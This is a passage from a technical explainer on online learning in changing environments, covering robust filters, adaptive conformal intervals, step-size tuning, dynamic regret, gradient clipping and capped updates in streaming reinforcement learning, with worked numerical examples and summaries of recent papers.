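When the current estimate is 10, with P = 1, R = 1 and c = 2, a reading of 12 moves the ordinary filter's estimate by 1 and the weighted filter's by 0.67. A faulty reading of 110 moves the ordinary filter's estimate by 50 and the weighted filter's by 0.04. With these settings, no single reading can move the weighted filter's estimate by more than 0.71.

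Duran-Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models and for linear approximations of nonlinear ones. They replace one observation with an arbitrarily bad one and measure the KL divergence between the two resulting posteriors. The divergence is bounded for their filter but has no upper limit for the ordinary filter.

They also trained small neural networks with 20 hidden units on data streams in which they had replaced about 10% of the target values with random numbers between −50 and 50. Two versions of their filter were the only methods that beat online gradient descent on both median error and running time. The ordinary filter had much higher error. In a separate object-tracking test, both versions ran as fast as the ordinary filter, while two earlier robust methods took up to 5.3 times as long.

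None of this helps much with the thermometer. Its error of 0.3 is small next to noise of 1, so hardly any reading looks unusual. The weights never exceed 1, which widens the posterior slightly, but with c = 2 the stated error after 1,000 readings still rounds to 0.03.

Weighting can even worsen the divergence problem. If the true temperature suddenly rises by 5, every correct reading looks like an outlier, and the first such reading moves the weighted filter about a seventh as far as it moves the ordinary filter. Duran-Martin and colleagues say their method doesn't cover sudden changes in the tracked quantity itself.

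### Adjusting intervals after each miss

Conformal methods keep the model's estimate and adjust the range of answers around it. In the basic version, a developer measures the model's errors on a calibration set of examples with known answers. The developer then makes each new prediction interval just wide enough that intervals of that width would have contained, say, 90% of those answers. The guarantee that new intervals will have this coverage requires the calibration and test data to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their statistics, and this assumption fails in a changing environment.

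Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption and correct the intervals as results come in. Let α be the target miss rate and A the miss rate that the method uses to set the next interval, so a lower A gives a wider one. After each outcome,

new A = A + γ × (α − miss)

where miss is 1 if the answer fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers A by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one prediction in ten misses.

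After T predictions, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(the larger of A₁ and 1 − A₁, plus γ) / (γ × T)

where A₁ is the starting value of A. The proof is short. When A falls below 0, the method allows every possible answer, so it can't miss and A stops falling. When A rises above 1, it allows no answer and always misses. A therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since A moves by γ times the gap between the target and the actual result at each step, the gaps can't add up to more than this range permits.

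The guarantee holds without any assumption about how the data arise, but the bound can stay loose for many predictions. Starting from A₁ = 0.1 with γ = 0.005, it is 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 after 10,000. Raising γ to 0.05 lowers the bound at 1,000 predictions to 1.9 points, but it also makes the intervals swing more between too wide and too narrow. In Gibbs and Candès's simplified model of a changing environment, the error bound is smallest when γ is the square root of twice the average change per step in the ideal A. If the ideal A moves by 0.0001 per step, this γ is 0.014.

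They tested the method with γ = 0.005 on stock volatility and on county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election, aiming for 90% coverage in both. They ordered the counties by time zone, from east to west, to imitate how results arrive on election night. The fixed method's coverage dropped when the time zone changed, while the adaptive method's stayed near 90%. The adaptive method also did well on all 12 stocks they examined. The four they show in detail are ones where the fixed method clearly failed, so those graphs make the adjustment look necessary more often than it is.

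Adaptive conformal inference can guarantee coverage only of the observations it receives, so it does not detect the badly mounted thermometer's error if it checks its intervals against further readings from that thermometer. Those readings share the estimate's error, so about 90% of them fall inside a 90% interval.

Accurate answers alone don't solve the problem either. Suppose an accurate thermometer supplies the correct temperatures, but the method still builds its intervals from the learner's stated error of 0.03. The interval misses 23 times in a row, until A drops below 0 and the interval becomes infinite. From then on, the method repeats a cycle of nine infinite intervals and one narrow interval that misses. Coverage approaches 90%, as the theorem guarantees, but the intervals are useless. The developer would also need to base the interval widths on the learner's actual errors against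 the accurate thermometer. Gibbs and Candès likewise found that a poorly scaled error measure made coverage swing much more widely in their stock test.

### Conformal prediction for language models

Zhou and Cheng (2025), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, applied conformal prediction to language models that learn one subject after another. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 trivia questions from each of five domains in turn. They then asked the model each test question many times and grouped similar answers. The prediction "interval" is the set of answers the model gives often enough.

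The cut-off came from calibration questions drawn from all five domains. The sets contained the correct answer more often than the target rate when easy geography questions dominated the test, and less often when harder entertainment questions did. The model was the same in both cases, so a learner can become overconfident because its users start asking about a harder subject.

Zhou and Cheng (ACL, July 2026) correct for this by estimating the mix of domains in the test questions. They assign each question to the nearest domain, using a numerical representation of its text, and adjust the totals for known sorting mistakes. They then give more weight to calibration questions from common domains. The estimated number of questions per domain was off by 1 to 11% on the trivia questions and by up to 24% on HotpotQA, a data set that requires several steps of reasoning. The model can also decline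 to answer when its sampled answers vary too much.

With these corrections, coverage on the trivia questions came close to the target. Reaching a high target took large sets, as the average number of answers per question shows:

| Test questions | 95% target | 90% target | 75% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly entertainment | 10.49 | 3.72 | 1.72 |
| Even mix | 7.95 | 3.38 | 1.62 |
| Mostly geography | 4.29 | 2.54 | 1.54 |

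A set of ten possible answers accurately reflects the model's uncertainty but is of little use to someone who asked a trivia question. Geography needed smaller sets, which Zhou and Cheng think is because it was the last domain in training.

The method can fail when a model has over-counted evidence, because a set can only contain answers that the model produces. If a model has read the same false statement so often that it gives the same wrong answer every time, the set won't include the correct answer at any cut-off. Such questions lower the coverage that the method can reach.

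Calibration also goes out of date whenever the weights change. Zhou and Cheng had to generate new answers to the calibration questions after each round of fine-tuning, because the scores from the earlier model no longer applied. They fine-tuned once per domain, but a model updated every five hours, like Cursor's Composer, would need fresh calibration several times a day.

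## How should the step size be set when the world is also changing?

For a fixed target, smaller steps reduce the scatter caused by noise and delay the damage from bias. When the target moves, a small step also makes the estimate lag behind it. The best step size balances this lag against the noise, so it depends on how fast the target moves, which the learner usually doesn't know.

### Balancing noise against lag

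Suppose the true value takes a random step with mean zero and variance q before each observation. The observation then adds independent noise of variance s². If the estimate's error had variance V, the target's step raises it to V + q. The update multiplies that error by 1 − a and adds a times the new noise, so

new V = (1 − a)² × (V + q) + a² × s²

V stops changing when

V = [(1 − a)² × q + a² × s²] / [a × (2 − a)]

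This is the tracking error, measured as a mean square. For small a it is roughly

a × s² / 2 + q / (2a)

The first part comes from noise and grows with the step size. The second comes from lag and shrinks with it. The sum is smallest at a = √q / s, where the two parts are equal. For s = 1 and q = 0.0001, the best step size is 0.01:

| Step size a | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
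| 0.1 | 0.0526 | 0.0004 | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0049 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0499 | 0.050 |

A step size that is wrong by a factor of c multiplies the error by about (c + 1/c) / 2. Doubling or halving the best step size therefore raises the error by only about 25%, while a tenfold mistake in either direction makes it about five times as large. Because the best step size depends on the square root of q, misjudging q by a factor of four also raises the error by about 25%.

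For larger steps the approximation breaks down. Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, give the exact optimum, which they credit to a 1981 paper by Richard Sutton. With r = q / s², it is

a = (−r + √(r² + 4r)) / 2

This gives a step size of 0.00995 for r = 0.0001 and 0.62 for r = 1. A Kalman filter whose process noise equals q settles at the same gain.

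### Random movement and steady movement

The calculation assumes that the target is as likely to reverse direction as to continue. If the true temperature instead rises by 0.01 at every reading, the squared movement per reading is still 0.0001, but the movements no longer cancel. The estimate then lags the true temperature by (1 − a) × 0.01 / a, which is 0.99 at a = 0.01. The best step size is now about 0.07, which still gives an error of 0.054, more than five times the best error for the random target.

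Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, proves a bound that holds however the target moves. For the running estimate, and apart from the effect of a poor starting value, the average squared error is at most

a × s² / (2 − a) + w / a²

where w is the average squared movement per step. The bound has to cover steady movement, so it is pessimistic about a target that wanders at random.

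Khodadadian also shows that, with independent, normally distributed noise and a moderate amount of movement, no estimator can improve on the worst-case error of a well-chosen constant step size by more than a fixed factor, even if it can use later observations. The factor in the proof is about 8,000, so the result is much more informative about how the error grows with noise and movement than about its size.

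The step size should be smaller when the noise is correlated. If consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, Khodadadian's tuned step size is about half what it is for independent noise and the error bound is about four times as high. Within a certain range of movement, no method can avoid that increase in error.

The same tradeoff applies to neural networks. *Learning During Detection* (2026) studies a radio receiver whose neural network keeps training while in use. Its error bound includes a noise term that rises as the step size increases and a lag term that falls. The lag term also grows with the square of the time between updates, so updating half as often quadruples it. *How Evaluation Choices Shape the Measured Benefit of Online Adaptation* (2026) found in forecasting experiments that data streams with a lot of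 drift and little noise tolerated larger steps.

### Why decaying steps fail in a changing world

When the world is not changing, a step size of 1/n is hard to improve on. It makes the estimate a plain average, whose error falls to zero as n grows, while a constant step size always leaves some random variation in the estimate.

For a target that takes random steps, the plain average eventually gets worse. It gives the target's jth step a weight of only (n − j + 1) / n, because j − 1 of the readings came before that step. Adding up the variance of the missing parts gives a total error of about

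s² / n + q × n / 3

With s = 1 and q = 0.0001, the error from a step size of 1/n reaches its minimum of 0.0115 after 173 observations, nearly as low as with the best constant step. It then rises to 0.33 after 10,000 observations and 33 after a million, when each new reading moves the estimate only a millionth of the way toward that reading. With a constant step of 0.01, the error is still 0.010 at that point.

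Any step size that shrinks to zero eventually has this problem. Degris and colleagues point out that such schedules are common in ordinary training, where the aim is to settle on one final answer. An online learner can use a decaying step size at the start, when it has seen little data, as long as the decay stops at a value above zero. In the thermometer example, the forgetting factor makes the gain start high and settle at 1 − λ.

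### Regret and dynamic regret

Unlike the tracking error, regret does not require a model of how the target moves. In each round the learner makes a choice, sees a loss and updates. Its static regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. Its dynamic regret instead subtracts the total loss of a sequence of choices that may change from round to round.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, give an example of how much static and dynamic regret can differ. For the first half of T rounds, the loss for a choice x is x², which is lowest at x = 0. For the second half it is x² − 2x, which is lowest at x = 1. The best fixed choice over all T rounds is 0.5, although it is not the best choice in any single round. A learner that always chooses 0.5 has no static regret, but its total loss is T/4 higher than that of a learner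 that switches from 0 to 1 halfway through. Hazan and Seshadhri showed that methods for minimising static regret tend towards this kind of average of the solutions that were best at different times.

Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, introduced the standard method, online gradient descent. It takes a gradient step on each new loss and, if the result falls outside the permitted range, moves it back to the nearest permitted point. The guarantee covers convex losses, which have no separate valleys in which the learner could get stuck. As Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, restate it, the dynamic regret is at most

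7D² / (4a) + D × P / a + a × T × G² / 2

D is the width of the permitted range, and G is the largest possible gradient. P is the path length, the total distance covered by the sequence of choices used for comparison.

The bound holds however the losses are generated, even if an opponent chooses them. When the learner is compared with a fixed choice, P is zero, and a step size proportional to 1/√T keeps the regret proportional to √T, so the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice. If the comparison moves, the same step size can be far too small. With D = G = 1 and T = 10,000, the best step size for a fixed comparison is 0.019, which limits the regret to 187. If the comparison moves by 0.01 per round, P is about 100, and the bound for that step size rises to about 5,500. A step size of 0.14 would lower the bound to about 1,430.

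It also matters what the learner is compared against. If each round contains one noisy reading, the best choice for that round is the reading itself, so a learner that tries to match the best choice in every round will fit the noise. Zhang and colleagues describe this as overfitting.

Besbes and colleagues measure regret against the choices that minimise the expected loss in each round. They limit how much the expected losses can change with a variation budget V, which caps the largest change at any point from one round to the next, added up over all rounds. For convex losses and noisy gradients, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee over T rounds grows as √T in a fixed world and as V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) in a changing one. For a million rounds and V = 1, these are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

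If V grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss can approach that of someone who knew every expected loss in advance. If V grows in proportion to T, no method can achieve this. Similarly, the randomly moving temperature never slows down, and more data can't reduce the error in tracking it below a certain level.

A simple method reaches the best rate: run online gradient descent and restart it on a fixed schedule. With blocks of B rounds, the regret is at most

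(T / B) × (static regret within one block) + 2 × B × V

A block should be long enough for the learner to find a good fixed choice, but short enough that the choice doesn't go out of date. If the static regret in a block of B rounds is √B, the best block length for a million rounds with V = 1 is about 4,000. Choosing this length requires knowing V in advance, and, as Zhang and colleagues note, the guarantee doesn't improve if the world changes less than expected.

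Neural network losses are nonconvex. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to nonconvex problems by limiting how much the gradients change over time, and its results agree with the earlier ones in the convex case.

### Running several step sizes at once

A learner that doesn't know the best step size can try many in parallel. Ader, the method of Zhang and colleagues, runs copies of online gradient descent whose step sizes double from one copy to the next. It averages their choices, giving more weight to copies with lower past losses. For 10,000 rounds it needs eight copies. In the example with a path length of 100, if losses lie in a range of width 1, its regret bound is about 2,270, compared with 1,430 for a step size chosen with knowledge of the path length and 5,500 for one tuned to a fixed target. Ader still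 assumes convex losses and known limits on the gradients and the range.

Khodadadian combines trackers in a similar way but scores them against an extra observation of the target each round. This observation can be noisy but must be unbiased. If it comes from the same faulty thermometer as the other readings, the tracker that best follows the faulty readings gets the most weight.

### Learning the step size from past errors

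IDBD (Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta), which Sutton published in 1992, adjusts one step size per weight as the data arrive. For the running estimate, with error = observation − old estimate, it does the following in order:

new log a = old log a + θ × error × h

new estimate = old estimate + new a × error

new h = (1 − new a) × h + new a × error

Here h is a fading sum of the estimate's recent moves, and the meta step size θ controls how fast the step size a changes. If the latest error has the same sign as the recent moves, the estimate hasn't moved far enough, so a rises. If the signs differ, the estimate has overshot, so a falls. Suppose a = 0.1, θ = 0.01 and h = 0, and the first error is 2. The estimate moves by 0.2, and h becomes 0.2. A second error of 2 then raises a by 0.4%, while an error of −2 lowers it by 0.4%.

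Degris and colleagues tested IDBD on a randomly moving target whose speed changed every 50,000 steps. IDBD tracked the best step size closely. RMSProp, a common method that divides each gradient by its recent typical size, changed the step size in the wrong direction. When the target sped up, the errors grew, so RMSProp divided by a larger number and took smaller steps when it needed larger ones.

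Adam, the usual optimiser for large neural networks, combines this division with momentum, a running average of past gradients. *Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) found that, on four synthetic problems, Adam tracked the target better than plain gradient descent when noise was high and drift was low, and worse in the opposite case. The paper's theory is consistent with these results, since averaging reduces noise but keeps old gradients in use after the target has moved. But the theory compares only upper bounds on the two methods' errors, so it doesn't prove which error is smaller.

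A practical weakness of IDBD is that the best value of its meta step size, θ, depends on the size of the target weights. When Degris and colleagues changed that size from 0.1 to 10, the best θ shifted by five orders of magnitude, while the best step size for plain gradient descent did not change.

A recent successor, FADE (Forgetting through Adaptive Decay), learns how fast each weight should forget. At every update it shrinks a weight by a fraction of its value and adjusts that fraction in much the same way as IDBD adjusts step sizes. Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, tested it on a problem with 20 weights. Fifteen of the true weights were always zero, and every 20 steps one of the other five changed sign. The mean squared prediction errors were:

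| Method | No noise | Noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step size | 3.63 | 5.12 |
| Fixed step size, fixed decay | 2.73 | 4.09 |
| FADE | 1.65 | 3.04 |
| IDBD | 1.49 | 2.94 |
| FADE and IDBD together | 1.25 | 2.65 |

Noise with variance 1 adds 1 to the error of even a perfect predictor. Every method's error rose by more than that, so noise also made tracking harder.

In neural networks, Ramesh and colleagues applied FADE only to the last layer, because its derivation assumes a linear model. On a stream of handwritten characters whose labels changed every 2,500 steps, FADE reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 61.2% for the best earlier method. But a well-chosen fixed decay on the last layer alone reached 80.1%. Learning the decay rate mainly helped by making a poor starting value much less harmful.

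In *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) choose how far the model's prediction should move, then calculate the step size that would produce that movement. For a simple prediction, the step size is the desired fraction of the error divided by the squared length of the prediction's gradient. For example, the toy network that multiplies its input by two weights might have an input of 1 and a target of 7. With weights 2 and 3, a step size of 0.0077 closes a tenth of the gap, but with weights 6 and 1 the same step size closes more than a quarter. The method reduces the step size to 0.0027 for weights 6 and 1, so both predictions move a tenth of the way to the target. Someone still has to choose the fraction, and its best value depends on noise and drift as before.

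### Estimating the rate of change

If a learner knew q and s, it could calculate the best step size directly. Both leave traces in the data. The difference between two readings k steps apart has variance

k × q + 2 × s²

The noise adds the same variance to the difference between two readings however far apart they are, while the target's movement adds more as the gap k grows. With s = 1 and q = 0.0001, this variance is 2.0001 for neighbouring readings and 2.1 for readings 1,000 steps apart. The learner can estimate q from the increase, but needs a long record because the increase is only 5%.

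A learner that ignored the noise and attributed all the variation between neighbouring readings to movement would estimate q at 2.0001 and choose a step size of 0.73. Its tracking error would be about 0.58, or 58 times the best possible value.

Wilson, Bu and Veeravalli (2019), in *Adaptive Sequential Machine Learning*, estimate the rate of change for models trained on a new batch of data in each period. They start from the distance between successive solutions and add an allowance for how far each may be from its true optimum. To find an upper limit on the change, they take an adjusted maximum of these estimates within short windows and average it over time. The largest estimate so far would be useless as a limit, because random errors would keep raising it until it covered the whole permitted range. They prove that their average, plus a correction, eventually stays above the true limit.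 The proof requires a known minimum curvature of the loss, independent samples within each period and gradients that are correct on average. A large neural network satisfies the curvature condition at best near a good solution.

Correlated noise makes these methods unreliable. If errors persist for many readings, readings further apart differ more even when the target is still, as they would if it were moving. Persistent errors also have the same sign several times in a row, which makes IDBD raise its step size. Under Khodadadian's result, the step should be smaller in this case. The two differ because that result is for tracking the true value, whereas IDBD learns to predict the next reading, including its error.

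### Restarting after a detected change

A learner can also keep a small or decaying step size while nothing seems to change, and restart when it detects a jump. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) uses a framework by Wei and Luo to obtain a regret guarantee without knowing the variation budget in advance. The guarantee covers the difficult case where the learner sees only the loss from its own choices.

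A learner can detect changes with a simple method based on the control charts used in quality control. Suppose it has averaged thousands of readings with standard deviation s = 1, and after every 25 new readings it compares their mean with the long-run average. The mean of 25 readings has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the learner restarts from those 25 if the gap exceeds 0.6. A jump of 5 will set off the detector within two checks, but a jump of 0.3 has only a 7% chance of setting it off at each check.

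Noise also causes false alarms. When nothing changes, it exceeds the limit in 0.27% of checks, or about 108 times in a million readings. Each time, the learner discards a precise average and starts again with a typical error of 0.2. A higher limit would prevent most false alarms but delay the response to real changes. The method handles slow change poorly at any setting, because it doesn't respond until the estimate is clearly wrong.

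The detector also treats any change in the readings as a change in the world. Suppose the thermometer works for 1,000 readings and then starts adding 2 to each reading. After 25 faulty readings, the plain average is only 0.05 too high. The detector, however, detects a gap of about 2 and restarts the learner from the faulty readings, which makes the estimate 2 too high. If the true temperature had risen by 2, the readings would have been the same and the restart would have been correct, so no rule that uses only this thermometer can be right in both cases.

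## What does a cap on each single update guarantee?

A cap on each update prevents any single observation, however extreme, from moving the model more than a set amount. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, as in the earlier example of the running estimate.

### Gradient clipping

Gradient clipping is a widely used cap for neural networks. The developer sets a threshold c, and the rule shortens any gradient longer than c:

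clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, c / length of gradient)

Clipping a gradient to a maximum norm c keeps its direction the same, and with step size a, no update moves the weights further than a × c. For example, with a step size of 0.01, a gradient of 100 moves a parameter by 1.0 without clipping, and clipping at 1 reduces that to 0.01.

Now suppose a biased data source produces a false gradient of 0.1 at every step, and nothing pulls the parameter back. The gradient is always below the threshold, so clipping never changes it. Each step moves the parameter by 0.001, so 1,000 steps move it by 1.0, as far as the uncapped spike did. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would halve this movement, but it would also halve the learner's response to correct gradients of the same size. An attacker can also keep each gradient under the threshold, so a learner may need a drift budget as well.

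Clipping the whole gradient also shrinks the updates to weights whose own slopes are not unusually large. If one weight has a slope of 100 and another has a slope of 1, clipping the gradient's norm to 1 divides both slopes by about 100.

### Lopsided noise

Clipping can make a learner settle on the wrong answer even when all its data are correct. Suppose it rains on one day in ten, and each rainy day brings 10 mm, so the average is 1 mm a day. For a running estimate, the gradient is the gap between the estimate and the reading. With clipping at 1, a dry day lowers an estimate of x by a × x, but a rainy day raises it by only a × 1. The two balance when

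0.9 × x = 0.1 × 1

The estimate therefore settles at 0.11 mm, a ninth of the true average. Neither more data nor a smaller step size fixes this. With a threshold of c mm, the estimate settles at c/9 mm, so the error disappears only when the threshold reaches 9 mm, the largest gap between a reading and the true average.

*Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) reports that clipping affects only the initial speed of learning when gradients are exact, but can cause a lasting bias when they are noisy. This bias disappears if the threshold exceeds the largest possible noise. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (2026) proves that the average clipped step still points in a direction that reduces the loss if the noise is bounded and the threshold is large enough relative to it.

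*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) found that clipping works well when gradient noise is roughly symmetric. With symmetric noise, clipping removes as much from above the true value as from below it, so the errors cancel. For asymmetric noise, the paper suggests adding random noise to each gradient before clipping, which reduces the bias from clipping but can slow learning.

*Weak-$L^\alpha$ Noise, Strong Guarantees* (2026) reports experiments in which a linear model was fitted to diabetes data. When the noise was lopsided, the error levelled off, at a lower value for larger clipping thresholds. The error kept falling at a fixed threshold when the noise was symmetric. The paper also shows that clipping bias does more harm where the loss is nearly flat. For a quadratic loss, a bias of b in the gradient shifts the answer by b divided by the curvature. A bias of 0.1 therefore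 shifts it by 0.1 if the curvature is 1, and by 10 if the curvature is 0.01.

A developer can shrink the bias by raising the threshold for longer runs. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a threshold that grows with the number of updates raised to the power 1/p, where p describes how rare extreme noise is. At p = 4, a run with 10,000 times as many updates uses a threshold ten times as high. However, an online learner has no planned end, so its threshold would keep growing and protect less and less against a single spike.

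A fixed threshold can also worsen results over long runs. In a click-prediction experiment, Suvorikova and colleagues chose a threshold on separate runs and kept it fixed. Clipping reduced the largest errors at an intermediate number of updates, but plain gradient descent did better in a longer run. They also prove that, for a simple quadratic loss with normally distributed noise, every fixed threshold makes the long-run average of the estimates less precise.

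### The passive-aggressive rule

Crammer, Dekel and colleagues (2006), in *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms*, cap the correction that a classifier makes after each example. A simple spam filter, for instance, multiplies each feature of an email by a weight and adds up the results. A positive score means spam. With y = +1 for spam and −1 for other mail, the loss is

loss = max(0, 1 − y × score)

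If the loss is zero, the rule leaves the weights alone. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that brings the loss to zero:

new weights = old weights + τ × y × features

τ = loss / (squared length of the features)

Suppose the weights are 2 and 1, and a spam email has both features equal to 1, so its score is 3. If a user wrongly marks it as legitimate, the loss is 4, τ is 2, and the weights become 0 and −1. The same email now scores −1, so one wrong label makes the filter let it through.

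Crammer and colleagues therefore add a cap C:

τ = min(C, loss / squared length of the features)

With C = 0.1, the weights become 1.9 and 0.9, and the email still scores 2.8. A second variant adds 1/(2C) to the denominator instead. It shrinks every correction but sets no maximum, so it is conservative without being bounded. In this example it lowers the score to 1.86.

The capped rule also comes with a limit on mistakes. Take any fixed set of weights of length U, and let L be its total loss on the same emails. If no feature vector is longer than R, a lemma in the paper implies that the capped rule makes at most

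max(R², 1/C) × (U² + 2 × C × L)

mistakes. For U = 5 and R = 2, the limit is 100 + 8L at C = 1, 100 + 2L at C = 0.25, and 250 + 2L at C = 0.1. Lowering the cap from 1 to 0.25 makes each wrong label less costly. Lowering it further only allows more mistakes while the filter is learning. The comparison is with fixed weights, though, so if the nature of spam keeps changing, L keeps growing and the limit becomes loose.

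### Overshooting-bounded gradient descent

A reinforcement learner usually stores its experiences and averages each update over many of them, which reduces the effect of any unusual one. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) study learners that use each experience once, as it arrives, and then discard it, so an unusual experience determines an entire update.

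The first version of their method used overshooting-bounded gradient descent (ObGD), which aims to stop a prediction from jumping past its target. Let δ be the prediction error and z a fading sum of recent gradients, called an eligibility trace. If S is the sum of the absolute values in z, the rule is

step size = a / max(1, a × κ × max(1, |δ|) × S)

new weights = old weights + step size × δ × z

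where a larger κ means more caution. The absolute changes in all the weights add up to the step size times |δ| × S. The denominator is at least a × κ × |δ| × S, so this total can never exceed 1/κ.

With κ = 2, the sizes of all the weight changes in one update add up to at most 0.5, however large the error is. In a network with a million weights and equal trace values, each weight can therefore move by at most 0.0000005. In their September 2026 revision, Elsayed and colleagues note that the rule can become increasingly conservative in larger networks, and they replace it.

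### Dividing by a running maximum

The new optimizer gives each weight its own cap. Let u be the raw increment for one weight, here δ times its entry in z. The optimizer keeps a decaying maximum v of the increment's size, starting from zero:

v = max(β × old v, |u|)

new weight = old weight + a × u / (v + ε)

where β is slightly below 1 and ε is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero. The proof that no weight moves by more than the step size takes two lines:

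1. v ≥ |u|, because v is the larger of two numbers and one of them is |u|.
2. The size of the change is therefore a × |u| / (v + ε) ≤ a × |u| / (|u| + ε) < a.

RMSProp has a weaker limit, because only a small part of a new gradient enters its running average. At a common decay rate of 0.999, a spike after a long quiet period can move a weight by almost 31.6 times the step size.

The running maximum protects well against spikes, but it can make a steady bias worse. If a weight receives nothing but a false increment of 0.1, v is also 0.1, and the optimizer takes a full step every time. With a step size of 0.01, the movements are:

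| Rule | One gradient of 100 | A gradient of 0.1 for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clipping at 1 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Running maximum | 0.01 | 10 |

Larger increments from other data would raise v and reduce the last figure. A spike also raises v, which slows the learning that follows. Elsayed and colleagues set β to 0.99995, so v takes about 13,900 steps to halve. If a weight's increments are usually about 1 and one faulty increment is 100, its next updates are about a hundredth of their normal size and take about 92,000 steps to recover fully.

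A cap on how much each weight can change also allows the network as a whole to move far. If a million weights each move by 0.01, the Euclidean distance between the old and new weights is 10.

### Learning without stored data

Elsayed and colleagues compared methods on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk. They reduced the memory of three standard algorithms, DQN, SAC and PPO, to a single experience. They also tested deep-network versions of two older algorithms designed to learn without stored data, Q-learning and incremental actor-critic. For each task, they used the best of 30 settings.

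Their own recipe, Stream-X, used one fixed setting per algorithm for all tasks of the same type. It combines the new optimizer with eligibility traces, sparse starting weights, and normalisation of the inputs, rewards and internal signals. The table gives median scores for two versions, Stream-SARSA and Stream-RAC. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 1 matches the best average result of any method in the comparison.

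| Tasks | Method | Stored experiences | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | DQN | 1 | under 0.001 |
| Atari | Q-learning | none | 0.148 |
| Atari | Stream-SARSA | none | 0.975 |
| Atari | DQN | 1,000,000 | 0.662 |
| Control | SAC | 1 | 0.044 |
| Control | PPO | 1 | 0.072 |
| Control | Incremental actor-critic | none | 0.003 |
| Control | Stream-RAC | none | 0.519 |
| Control | Better of SAC and PPO on each task | 1,000,000 or 2,048 | 1.0 |

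Without stored data, the standard algorithms barely learned, and incremental actor-critic diverged on 35 of the 50 control tasks. Stream-X did better than ordinary DQN on Atari but scored well below the better of SAC and PPO on control tasks.

The recipe could also adapt to change. In one test, the floor under a simulated four-legged robot switched between high and low friction every 2 million steps. Another version of the recipe, Stream-AC, recovered after every switch and did better the fifth time it faced each friction level than the first. The performance of SAC with a million stored experiences collapsed after the first switch and stayed poor.

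### How much of this is due to the cap?

Elsayed and colleagues removed one component of their method at a time on ten tasks, which separates the optimizer's effect from that of normalising inputs and rewards. Replacing the optimizer with plain gradient descent caused severe instability and collapse on one robot task, Ant. On the Atari game Enduro, this change hurt the final score more than any other removal.

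They don't separate the effect of the cap from that of the optimizer's rescaling. Dividing by v limits large increments and enlarges small ones, and the plain version kept the same step size but lost both effects. A direct test would either keep the rescaling but let spikes exceed the cap, or clip large increments without enlarging small ones.

*Squeezing More from the Stream* (Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues, 2026) compares the older rule, ObGD, with plain gradient descent plus a target network (a second copy of the network that supplies the learning targets), keeping the normalisation in both. ObGD had the higher mean score on 26 Atari games after 100 million frames (0.79 against 0.59, where 1 is human level) and on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games (27 against 16). It scored lower on a third set of games, Octax (16 against 47). The target network may itself have stabilised learning,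 so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cap either.

They also found that adding a second training objective, predicting the network's future internal states, lowered ObGD's mean Atari score after 40 million frames from 0.48 to 0.28. The two objectives' updates often pulled the weights in opposing directions. Removing the part of the second update that lay along the first raised the score to 0.61.

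### Adapting a trained robot

The older rule also did well in a September 2026 robotics study. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, first trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal. They then changed its body, its goal or the floor and let it learn from single experiences for 1.5 million steps. The table gives the best success rate each method reached, averaged over five runs:

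| Change | No further learning | Adam | ObGD | PPO with batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken leg | 6% | 19% | 94% | 41% |
| Shifted goal | 0% | 11% | 81% | 6% |
| Slippery floor | 0% | 3% | 42% | 0.4% |

These peaks overstate ObGD's overall performance. Averaged over the whole adaptation period, it succeeded 64%, 31% and 11% of the time. The Adam version also lacked eligibility traces, so the cap may not fully explain why it did worse.

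Capping each update was not enough to keep learning stable in tasks that involved handling objects. With the settings from the walking experiments, every capped method tended to diverge quickly, even before anything changed, and Vitchutripop and colleagues had to retune κ extensively. When they shifted the goal for a robot arm that pushed a cube, the best variant reached 78% success, but all the variants then declined to about 20%, so the cap did not preserve what the robot had just learned. They suggest that such tasks may require greater precision.

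### Choosing the effect instead of the step

The caps above limit movement in the weights, while the intentional updates of Sharifnassab and colleagues control the change in the output. Because each prediction moves by a fixed fraction of its error, an error ten times as large still causes a change ten times as large. For a policy, which assigns probabilities to actions, the team aims for

change in log-probability = η × advantage / average size of advantage

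where the advantage is how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. This sets a typical change of η but no maximum. With η = 0.01, a typical good outcome multiplies the action's probability by about 1.01, while one 50 times as surprising multiplies it by about 1.65.

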